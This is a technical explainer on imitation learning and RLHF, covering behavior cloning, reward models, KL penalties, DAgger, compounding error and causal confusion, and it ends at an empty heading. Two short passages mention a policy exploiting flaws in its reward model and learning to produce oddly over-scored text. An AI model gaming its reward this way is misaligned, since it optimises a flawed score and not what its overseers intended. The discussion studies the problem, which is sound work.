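# Imitation Learning and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Robustness and Limits

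## Two ways to learn from people

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two families of methods for training an AI system on data from people. In imitation learning, people do the task and the system learns to copy them. In RLHF, the system does the task, people judge the results, and training makes the results they rate highly more likely. Both began in robotics and simulated environments. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly use both, one after the other.

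Summarization, for example, can supply both kinds of data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary. The team's filtered collection held 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model can learn directly from these summaries by copying them. The team also paid people to read a post with two candidate summaries and pick the better one, and gathered 64,832 of these choices. A model can learn from the choices too, but less directly, because a choice isn't a summary it can copy.

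### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. For the summarizer, the situation is the post plus the summary so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. A trajectory is one complete sequence of situations and actions, here a full summary of one post. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in a trajectory, at most about 48 in this task.

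*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formulates language-model training in these terms. It notes that text is simpler than most control problems in one way, because each action has exactly one result, the existing text plus one token. A robot that sends its motors the same command twice from the same starting position may end up in two different places.

If each step earns a reward $r(s,a)$, the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the expected return of a policy is the average over the trajectories that this policy produces:

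$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory. In summarization, the reward comes once, for the finished text, so the return is a single score $r(x,y)$ for summary $y$ of post $x$. The reward that matters is how good people would find the summary on reflection, but nobody can write it down. Demonstrations and judgments are two kinds of indirect evidence about it.

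### Copying the demonstrations

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or other expert produces for the learner to copy. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each step of each demonstration as a separate prediction problem: given the situation, predict what the demonstrator did. The loss, which training makes as small as it can, is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions:

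$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim D}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. Suppose a poster wrote three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The loss is then 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11, or 2.41, and most of it comes from the token that the model thought unlikely. When the policy is a pretrained language model and the demonstrations are written answers, practitioners call the procedure supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, likewise describe SFT as imitation of an expert without any explicit reward.

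This loss trains the model only on situations that come from the demonstrator. When the model predicts the fifth token of a summary, a person wrote the first four, so the model never has to continue its own text. The loss also has no term for quality. As Stiennon and colleagues observe, it distinguishes inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym only through the probabilities of the words involved.

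### Learning from judgments

RLHF usually starts with behavior cloning. Training an SFT model on demonstrations gives a policy that already writes passable summaries.

The second step turns human choices into a score. The developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a post and a summary and outputs one number. To connect numbers to choices they use a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

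$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two summaries with equal scores each have an even chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring summary a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to the score of every summary of a post would change no prediction, so Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention at the average score of the posters' own summaries.

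Training the reward model is again a prediction problem. With $y_w$ for the summary that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one that the rater passed over, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen summary two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

In the third step the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of summaries that score better than expected and lowers the rest. The policy does not chase the score alone. Its objective is

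$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model, KL measures how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice the developers subtract $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ from the score of each sampled summary, so a summary that has become ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model loses $2.3\beta$ points. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of output and keeps summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

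People do no labeling in the third step, because the reward model scores the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with human rankings and another 31,000 with no human labels. They also got more comparisons from each ranking session by showing a labeler four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

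### The two directions of KL divergence

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it averages over outcomes from the first distribution. Putting people first and the policy second gives the forward KL, and swapping them gives the reverse KL. Suppose that half of all posters end their summary with the question they want answered (outcome A) and half only describe their situation (outcome B).

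| Policy's probabilities of A and B | Forward KL (people ‖ policy) | Reverse KL (policy ‖ people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 3.91 | 0.69 |

As the policy's probability of B approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, because B still has half the weight in the average and the ratio there keeps growing. The reverse KL levels off at 0.69, the logarithm of 2. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, states the general rule that an outcome the policy never produces contributes nothing to the reverse KL, however common it is in the target. The paper adds that the policy can therefore collapse onto one outcome without penalty. This is a little too strong, because the probability that leaves B has to go to A, which produces a finite penalty of 0.69.

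Both columns still reach zero at the same place, so a policy able to match people exactly would do so under either measure. The choice of direction matters when the policy cannot match them. For example, posters might write A and B 49.9% of the time each, and a garbled mixture of the two styles the other 0.2%. A small model might only be able to commit to A (98% A, 1% B, 1% garbled) or cover both styles and often muddle them (35% A, 35% B, 30% garbled). The forward KL is 1.61 for committing and 0.34 for covering, so it favors the model that covers both styles, despite its garbled output. The reverse KL is 0.64 for committing and 1.25 for covering, so it favors the model that writes one style cleanly.

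Behavior cloning minimizes the forward KL from the demonstrations to the policy. This follows from the loss: the average runs over what people did, and the cost of a demonstrated action goes to infinity as its probability goes to zero. Jiang and colleagues bring out the same property by rewriting SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. The policy samples a summary and earns nothing unless it has reproduced the poster's summary exactly, in which case it earns one divided by the probability it gave that summary. The rarer the match, the larger the prize. (As a recipe this would be hopeless, since a model would almost never hit on the exact wording, but on average the updates are identical.)

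RLHF involves the reverse KL, in a slightly roundabout way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the policy that would maximize the penalized objective if the network could represent any distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reference policy, tilted toward high scores. Substituting it into the objective shows that reward minus penalty equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Maximizing one is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted target.

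RLHF narrows a model's output partly because reverse KL concentrates, but this is probably the smaller cause. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself is usually narrow, so even a policy that matched it perfectly would lack variety. Suppose the SFT model writes A and B equally often and A's reward is one point higher, which means that raters choose A 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the target also gives A 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A odds of about 22,000 to 1, so a model that matched it would almost never write B, even though raters choose B 27% of the time.

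Equal rewards do not restore variety either. If A and B earn the same reward and the SFT model wrote A nine times as often, the target keeps the nine-to-one ratio for every value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this case because it is common when an automatic checker, rather than human judgment, marks answers right or wrong. They also find that changing the penalty to a forward KL does not reliably produce broad coverage, so the usual slogans about the two KL directions do not apply to the choice of penalty.

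With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They object that a model's spread of outputs carries information about its uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often a poor one. They grant, though, that there is a case for keeping only the top output when a reader wants just the best summary.

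### Where the methods came from

The usual starting point for behavior cloning is *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988), which trained a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted van from camera and range-finder images. This first version learned from 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, each paired with a steering direction that would bring the vehicle back to the road's center, though accounts of the field often say it learned from a human driver. It then drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path. Pomerleau had planned to use human driving later, and did so in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), where the network learned from about five minutes of a person's driving and went on to steer at up to 20 miles per hour. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) applied the name to programs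 that turned the logged actions of skilled operators into a control strategy, and reported that the early clones were brittle.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain the expert's behavior, then trains a policy on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the difference as learning why an expert acts instead of how. A lecture at McGill University (2024) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who posed a version of it for control systems in 1964. According to the lecture, the main attraction is that the reward is often a much shorter description of a task than the best policy is. For example, "reach the far side without hitting anything" is much shorter than a description of the steering required. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*,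 gave the problem its modern form and characterized all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. There are always many such rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, so demonstrations alone can't identify the expert's reward.

Christiano and colleagues used human judgments instead of demonstrations because people can recognize some behavior that they cannot perform, such as the movements of a simulated robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The reward model scored each clip by adding up the rewards of its steps. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made reward, from about an hour of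 human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues used the method to train large language models to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, using demonstrations and rankings from about 40 contractors. The three steps in that paper became the standard account of RLHF.

### Three differences in one comparison

The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning combines three choices: whether people supply demonstrations or judgments, whether training fits a policy directly or fits a reward first and derives the policy from it, and whether the behavior in the training data is the person's or the learner's own. Behavior cloning takes the first option in each case and RLHF takes the second, but other methods mix them.

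| Method | What people supply | What training fits | Whose behavior is in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, including SFT | Demonstrations | A policy | The person's |
| DAgger | Demonstrated actions | A policy | Largely the learner's |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | A reward, then a policy | The person's, then the learner's |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Judgments | A policy | A fixed set of outputs, usually from the SFT model |
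| RLHF | Judgments | A reward, then a policy | The learner's |

DAgger is behavior cloning in which the learner acts and the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, so that human choices train the policy without a separate reward model or new samples.

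The last column simplifies RLHF, which uses two sets of outputs, the ones people compare and the ones the policy writes during reinforcement learning. Only the second set has to come from the current policy. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from SFT models. Stiennon and colleagues included the posters' own summaries among the candidates, so some of the judgments were about human writing.

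Separating the three differences helps trace a failure to its cause. If a policy goes wrong in situations no demonstrator met, the problem is whose behavior is in the data, and DAgger addresses it without using a reward. If a policy exploits flaws in its reward model, the problem is what training fitted. Inverse reinforcement learning can have this problem too, even though its human data are all demonstrations.

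The distinction also affects what we can conclude from a head-to-head result. In the summarization experiments, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Part of this large gap is due to length. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of their lead at the 6.7-billion-parameter size. The rest could come from the raters' judgments, the reward model, or training on the model's own outputs, because all three changed together. The models also didn't learn from equal amounts of human data, since the RLHF model started as an SFT model and so learned from both the posters' summaries and the raters' choices.

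## Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A cloned policy learns only from situations a demonstrator reached, but in use it must act in situations its own earlier actions produced. A mistake may lead to a situation unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. It is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those encountered in use.

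### What a 1% mistake rate costs

Suppose a cloned driver picks the wrong action at 1% of steps, a drive lasts 100 steps, and every good step earns one point. If the driver recovers at once, each mistake costs one point and the average drive loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. If the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, the drive also loses every later step. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $H-t+1$ points, so the expected loss is

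$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;=\; H - \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\Big(1-(1-\epsilon)^H\Big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, this is about 37 points. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same sum to explain compounding error informally.

The loss also grows faster than the length of the drive. At a mistake rate of 0.1%, a 100-step drive into possible ditches loses 4.9 points on average and a 200-step drive loses 18.8. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, because a longer drive has more chances for a mistake and more steps to lose after it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this shape:

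$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; H^2 \epsilon$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the learner's mistake rate in the situations that the expert reaches. For the 1% driver, the bound is 100 points, which is uninformative because a 100-step drive can't lose more than that. The bound is more useful for showing how task length matters, since keeping the same guarantee on a task ten times as long requires a mistake rate a hundred times lower.

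### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

One remedy is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which has the expert label the learner's own situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set it out in five steps:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The learner runs its policy and records every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
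3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the labels to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions during early rounds, because the first policies are often so poor that they mostly visit states a better policy would never reach.

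After enough rounds (a number that grows roughly in proportion to $uH$), DAgger finds a policy with

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; u H \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

The quantity $u$ measures recoverability as the most points a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When recovery is immediate, $u$ is 1, and a 1% mistake rate over 100 steps loses about 1 point, plus the constant. When recovery loses five points, $u$ is 5 and the total loss is about 5 points, plus the constant. In the ditch case, even an expert can't drive the car out, so $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the quadratic bound returns.

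The two bounds also measure mistakes on different situations. In the DAgger bound, $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations that the learners reached over $N$ rounds. A small model might copy an expert well along the middle of the road but be unable to fit the expert's recoveries as well. Then $\epsilon_N$ is larger than $\epsilon$, and DAgger loses some of its advantage.

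Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls, and the game puts it back in the center of the track. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstrations because the expert's laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With one lap of labels per round, the DAgger-trained kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

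The second test, on *Super Mario Bros.*, used a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario never learned what to do when pressed up against one and often got stuck there. The Mario trained with DAgger also got stuck, but the planner then labeled those situations with the correct action. After training on these labels, Mario covered about 3,000 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units in length.

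The gain was much smaller in a third test, where the model read handwritten words one letter at a time, with its previous guess as an extra input. The model trained by cloning read 83.6% of letters correctly, and the one trained with DAgger read 85.5%. A wrong guess probably does little damage here, because the model still gets the image of the next letter.

### What DAgger asks of people

The kart expert had to supply about 1,000 steering labels per lap. The controller steered five times a second, so 20 rounds took more than an hour of labeling for one track. The labeling is also awkward because people normally steer by watching the effect of their last movement, and here their movements don't affect the kart. On a real road, DAgger would also require someone to let a bad policy drive. For a summarizer, a person would have to read the model's half-written summaries and supply the right next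 token for each.

Other methods let people intervene instead. In HG-DAgger, a variant from 2019, a person watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when it gets into trouble and hands control back once the car is safe. The learner trains on the stretches the person drove. In RaC, a robotics method from 2025, the person brings the robot back to a familiar situation and then demonstrates how to continue the task. People find it easier to act when they have real control, and they don't have to label the parts that went well. But someone has to watch the whole time and step in early enough, and the data only cover the failures that person noticed.

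### When the number of demonstrations is what counts

The quadratic bound takes the mistake rate as given, but a developer would rather know how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations, which is a different question. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example requires a learner that keeps making mistakes at a fixed rate. Behavior cloning solves the same example perfectly after one demonstration.

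Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite number of situations, $|S|$, in which the right action may be different at every step. Behavior cloning from $N$ demonstrations of a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in a given situation and step, loses at most about $|S|H^2/N$. No other algorithm does better in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert what to do while it acts. This is consistent with the DAgger bound, because the worst case includes tasks in which nobody can recover from a mistake. In a situation that never came up in training, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead. If it knows in advance where every action leads, as with a perfect simulator, the loss falls to at most about $|S|H^{3/2}/N$.

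Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the horizon factor altogether under four conditions:

- The learner minimizes the log loss, the usual loss for behavior cloning and SFT.
- The expert is realizable, meaning that the learner's class of policies can represent the expert exactly. (This can fail if, for example, the expert sees something that the learner can't.)
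- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does.
- The total reward of a trajectory is at most $R$, however long the trajectory is.

For a deterministic expert, a finite class of policies $\Pi$ and $n$ demonstrations, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, a total reward of at most 1, and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is 0.14 at 95% confidence, whether the trajectories have 50 steps or 500.

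The horizon can still matter through the reward or the policy class. If each step can earn up to one point, then $R = H$. If each step has its own parameters, the learner has $H$ separate policies to learn. Foster and colleagues give these rates, with constants left out. $d$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, and $d_1$ is the same quantity for the largest class at any single step.

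| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most $R$ | $R\,d/n$ | $HR\,d_1/n$ |
| Up to 1 point per step ($R = H$) | $H\,d/n$ | $H^2 d_1/n$ |

The quadratic rate survives in only one of the four cells, the one that matches the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues.

The proof compares whole trajectories instead of single steps. As long as the learner and a deterministic expert choose the same actions, they encounter the same situations. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The learner can lose reward only on trajectories where they disagree, and it loses at most $R$ on each.

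The same mistake rate of 1% per step can produce very different shares of drives with at least one mistake. If mistakes are independent, 63% of 100-step drives contain at least one. If the learner instead gets every step wrong on 1% of drives, such as those on gravel roads, and makes no mistakes on the rest, only 1% of drives contain a mistake. The average loss is then at most 1 point, even if the learner loses every point on the gravel drives. The quadratic bound has to allow for mistakes spread over all the drives. Foster and colleagues show that with the log loss and $n$ full demonstrations, the share of trajectories with any disagreement shrinks like $1/n$, regardless of their length.

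This weakens the case for DAgger as a way to handle long horizons. When each step is worth one point, no imitation algorithm can guarantee a loss below a constant times $H/n$ on every problem, even if it can query the expert and recovery is immediate. Behavior cloning already achieves that rate when parameters are shared, as Foster and colleagues note they are in nearly all practical imitation learning.

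DAgger can still outperform behavior cloning for other reasons. In one two-step task constructed as an example, the expert's opening move follows a complicated random pattern, but the right response to a bad opening is simple. Behavior cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can get the opening wrong and learn the correction.

Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy. The loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and if each step is worth one point, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $H^2$. If the whole trajectory gets one bounded score, as in summarization, there is still no horizon factor.

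### Tests with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and in BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the reward to keep the expert's total near 1. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between learner and expert in Walker2d hardly changed as the horizon grew. In BeamRider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data.

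The gap did grow with length in a text task, where a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policy needed to close more brackets. As evidence, they show that the expert network's weights grew with the length of the task. In a simple driving game with obstacles, both effects were mild. A long task can therefore be hard to imitate because there is more to learn, even if errors don't compound.

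These tests favored behavior cloning in one respect. All the experts were neural networks, and each learner had the same architecture as its expert, so it was able to represent the expert's policy exactly. This is not guaranteed when the demonstrators are human.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly on most trajectories. This is possible with tokens or game buttons, but usually not with a continuous action such as a steering angle. If the expert turns the wheel by 3 degrees and the learner turns it by 3.01, that counts as a disagreement, and the same will happen at almost every step. Every trajectory then contains a disagreement, and the guarantee only bounds the learner's shortfall in reward by the largest shortfall possible.

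Small imitation errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where the effect of any small push dies away exponentially fast. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this with examples in which the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. After $H$ steps, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error when it controls the system can be at least about $1.05^H$ times its error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. That factor is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200.

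The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has a state with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and an action $u$ that pushes on $x$. For one setting of their construction, $x$ changes as follows:

$$\text{System A: } x_{\text{next}} = 1.5x + 0.75y + u \qquad\quad \text{System B: } x_{\text{next}} = -0.875x + 0.75y + u$$

In the relevant demonstrations $x$ is always zero, so nobody sees how the expert would react to any other value. The visible part of the expert's behavior is $u = -0.75y$ in both systems, which cancels the $y$ term. A learner that copies this must still choose some reaction to $x$. If it adds $ax$ to its action, then

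$$\text{System A: } x_{\text{next}} = (1.5 + a)\,x \qquad\quad \text{System B: } x_{\text{next}} = (-0.875 + a)\,x$$

A deviation in $x$ shrinks only if the factor multiplying it lies between −1 and 1. This requires $a$ to be between −2.5 and −0.5 in System A, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in System B. No value satisfies both, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. The best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, makes deviations grow by 19% per step in either system, or about 31-fold in 20 steps. The first small deviation comes from another part of the task, where the expert's action follows a curve that no finite set of demonstrations determines exactly.

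Doing nothing would have been safe in System A, because $y$ responds to $x$ and pulls it back toward zero, but imitating the expert cancels that pull. In a simulation of a system built this way, the error in use rose during training while the error on held-out demonstrations kept falling, so a developer who looked only at the validation loss would have kept training. Random actions did better over time than any of the learned policies.

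The theorem covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a policy of this simple kind. This includes inverse reinforcement learning if the learner can't practice in the environment. It is a worst-case result, though. Behavior cloning performed well on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

### Ways around the exponential

Simchowitz and colleagues show that more complex policies can get around their construction. A time-dependent policy could alternate between $a = -1.5$, which brings $x$ to zero in System A, and $a = 0.875$, which does so in System B. The wrong choice multiplies the deviation by 2.375, and the right choice removes it at the next step. A policy that picks between the two at random also soon brings $x$ to zero in most runs, although in a few runs the deviation grows much larger first.

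Diffusion policies and action chunking, both popular in robotics, have some of these properties. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, so the randomness of its actions can depend on the situation. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. On the hard example, diffusion policies did better than ordinary behavior cloning, and adding chunks of four or eight actions helped further.

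Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why chunking works in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Each time the learner reacts to the state it observes, it may amplify a deviation. During a chunk it doesn't react, and a stable system shrinks the deviation by itself. If the chunk is long enough, this shrinking outweighs any amplification from the learner's next reaction. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner's error when deployed is then at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, and that the constant doesn't grow with the horizon. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants.

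Researchers tested action chunking on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, using an expert policy they had trained first. Carrying out somewhat longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long chunks but using only the first action did not have the same effect. The arm's low-level controller keeps the arm stable by continually moving the hand toward the commanded position. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

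Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system is unstable when left alone, any policy learned only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can, in the worst case, have an error that doubles at every step, even if the policy uses memory and randomness. They also show that behavior cloning avoids exponential error if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's own control is stable.

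Zhang and colleagues get such data by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the expert slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. Pomerleau's simulated road pictures, labeled with corrective steering, had served a similar purpose.

In Zhang and colleagues' main theorem, half of the demonstrations are undisturbed, because a learner that sees only disturbed runs may misjudge the normal path. The labels also have to be the intended actions. In HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended ones gave results about as good as DAgger's. The method needs only one round of data collection, during which it never runs the learner's policy. That makes it attractive where expert time is scarce, but the experts in these tests were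 again trained networks, and noise may be unwelcome in delicate work. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction with an expert would add.

### Which result applies

The effect of small mistakes depends mainly on whether the learner can reproduce the expert's actions exactly. If it can, each action either matches or doesn't, and enough demonstrations make it rare for a trajectory to contain any mistake. If it can only come close, small errors are always present, and the outcome depends on whether the learner's own reactions shrink or amplify them. Rounding a robot's actions to discrete values, such as one of 256 steering angles, makes exact matches possible, but Simchowitz and colleagues observe that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

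Language models are closer to the favorable case because their actions are tokens, they use the same parameters at every step, and an answer often gets one bounded score. The other conditions are less likely to hold, because people don't write the same answer twice and nothing guarantees that a model can represent how they write.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning deals with compounding error by training on the learner's own trajectories. If a summarizer tends to ramble after an odd opening, the rambling appears in training and lowers the score. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require an expert to write the correct continuation.

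However, the reward has to be accurate in those situations. Raters mostly compared outputs from earlier models, so a reward model may be scoring text unlike any they judged. The distribution shift then affects the reward model instead of the policy, and an overly high score for odd text could teach the policy to write more of it.

Reinforcement learning also has to find good behavior before it can reinforce it. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and only one sequence earns a reward. A random policy finds that sequence about once in a million attempts. A cloned policy that makes each choice correctly 95% of the time finds it in 36% of attempts. So even a set of demonstrations too small to produce a reliable policy can give reinforcement learning a workable start. Starting some attempts partway along an expert's route also helps, because fewer choices remain before the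 reward.

It is less clear how much this kind of practice helps with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove exponential bounds only for learners that can't practice in the environment. They list the benefits and limits of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in this setting as an open question.

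## When the demonstrator knows something the learner does not

The best guarantees for behavior cloning assume that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. That assumption fails when the demonstrator acts on information that the learner never receives. Even a learner that receives all the information it needs can fit the demonstrations by relying on the wrong inputs. In either case, the policy may predict held-out demonstrations very well and still fail in use.

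### Braking because the brake light is on

The standard example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings of the road and dashboard, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The network trained with the light visible learns to brake only when the light is on, so it drives badly on the road, while the other network drives well.

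The mistake is easy to make because braking lasts many frames. If a stop takes 20 frames, the light is already on in 19 of them, so a rule based only on the light gets just one frame per stop wrong, but that is the frame in which the driver decides to brake. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by adding the expert's previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that were given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the validation loss and the game score.

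They also report another team's driving experiment, which compared a policy that received the car's past positions with one that didn't. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

More demonstrations can, in principle, fix this kind of confusion. The pedestrian is visible, so some policy fits every frame, including the first frame of each stop, and with enough data the loss will favor that policy. The experiments suggest that this can take a lot of data.

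The proposed remedy is to find out which inputs the expert uses. Training hides random subsets of the inputs, so one network learns a policy for every subset. The method then runs some of these policies and either records the total reward of each attempt or asks the expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, but a linear model scores each input separately, which leaves only 30 weights to estimate.

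With rewards, this method recovered most of the lost performance in both control tasks within tens of attempts. With expert queries, it beat DAgger, which needed hundreds of queries in one task and tens of thousands in the other to do as well. The queries did not help in the Atari games. The method also needs each input to be either relevant or irrelevant, and mixing one task's inputs together lowered performance.

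### Treating a guess as inside knowledge

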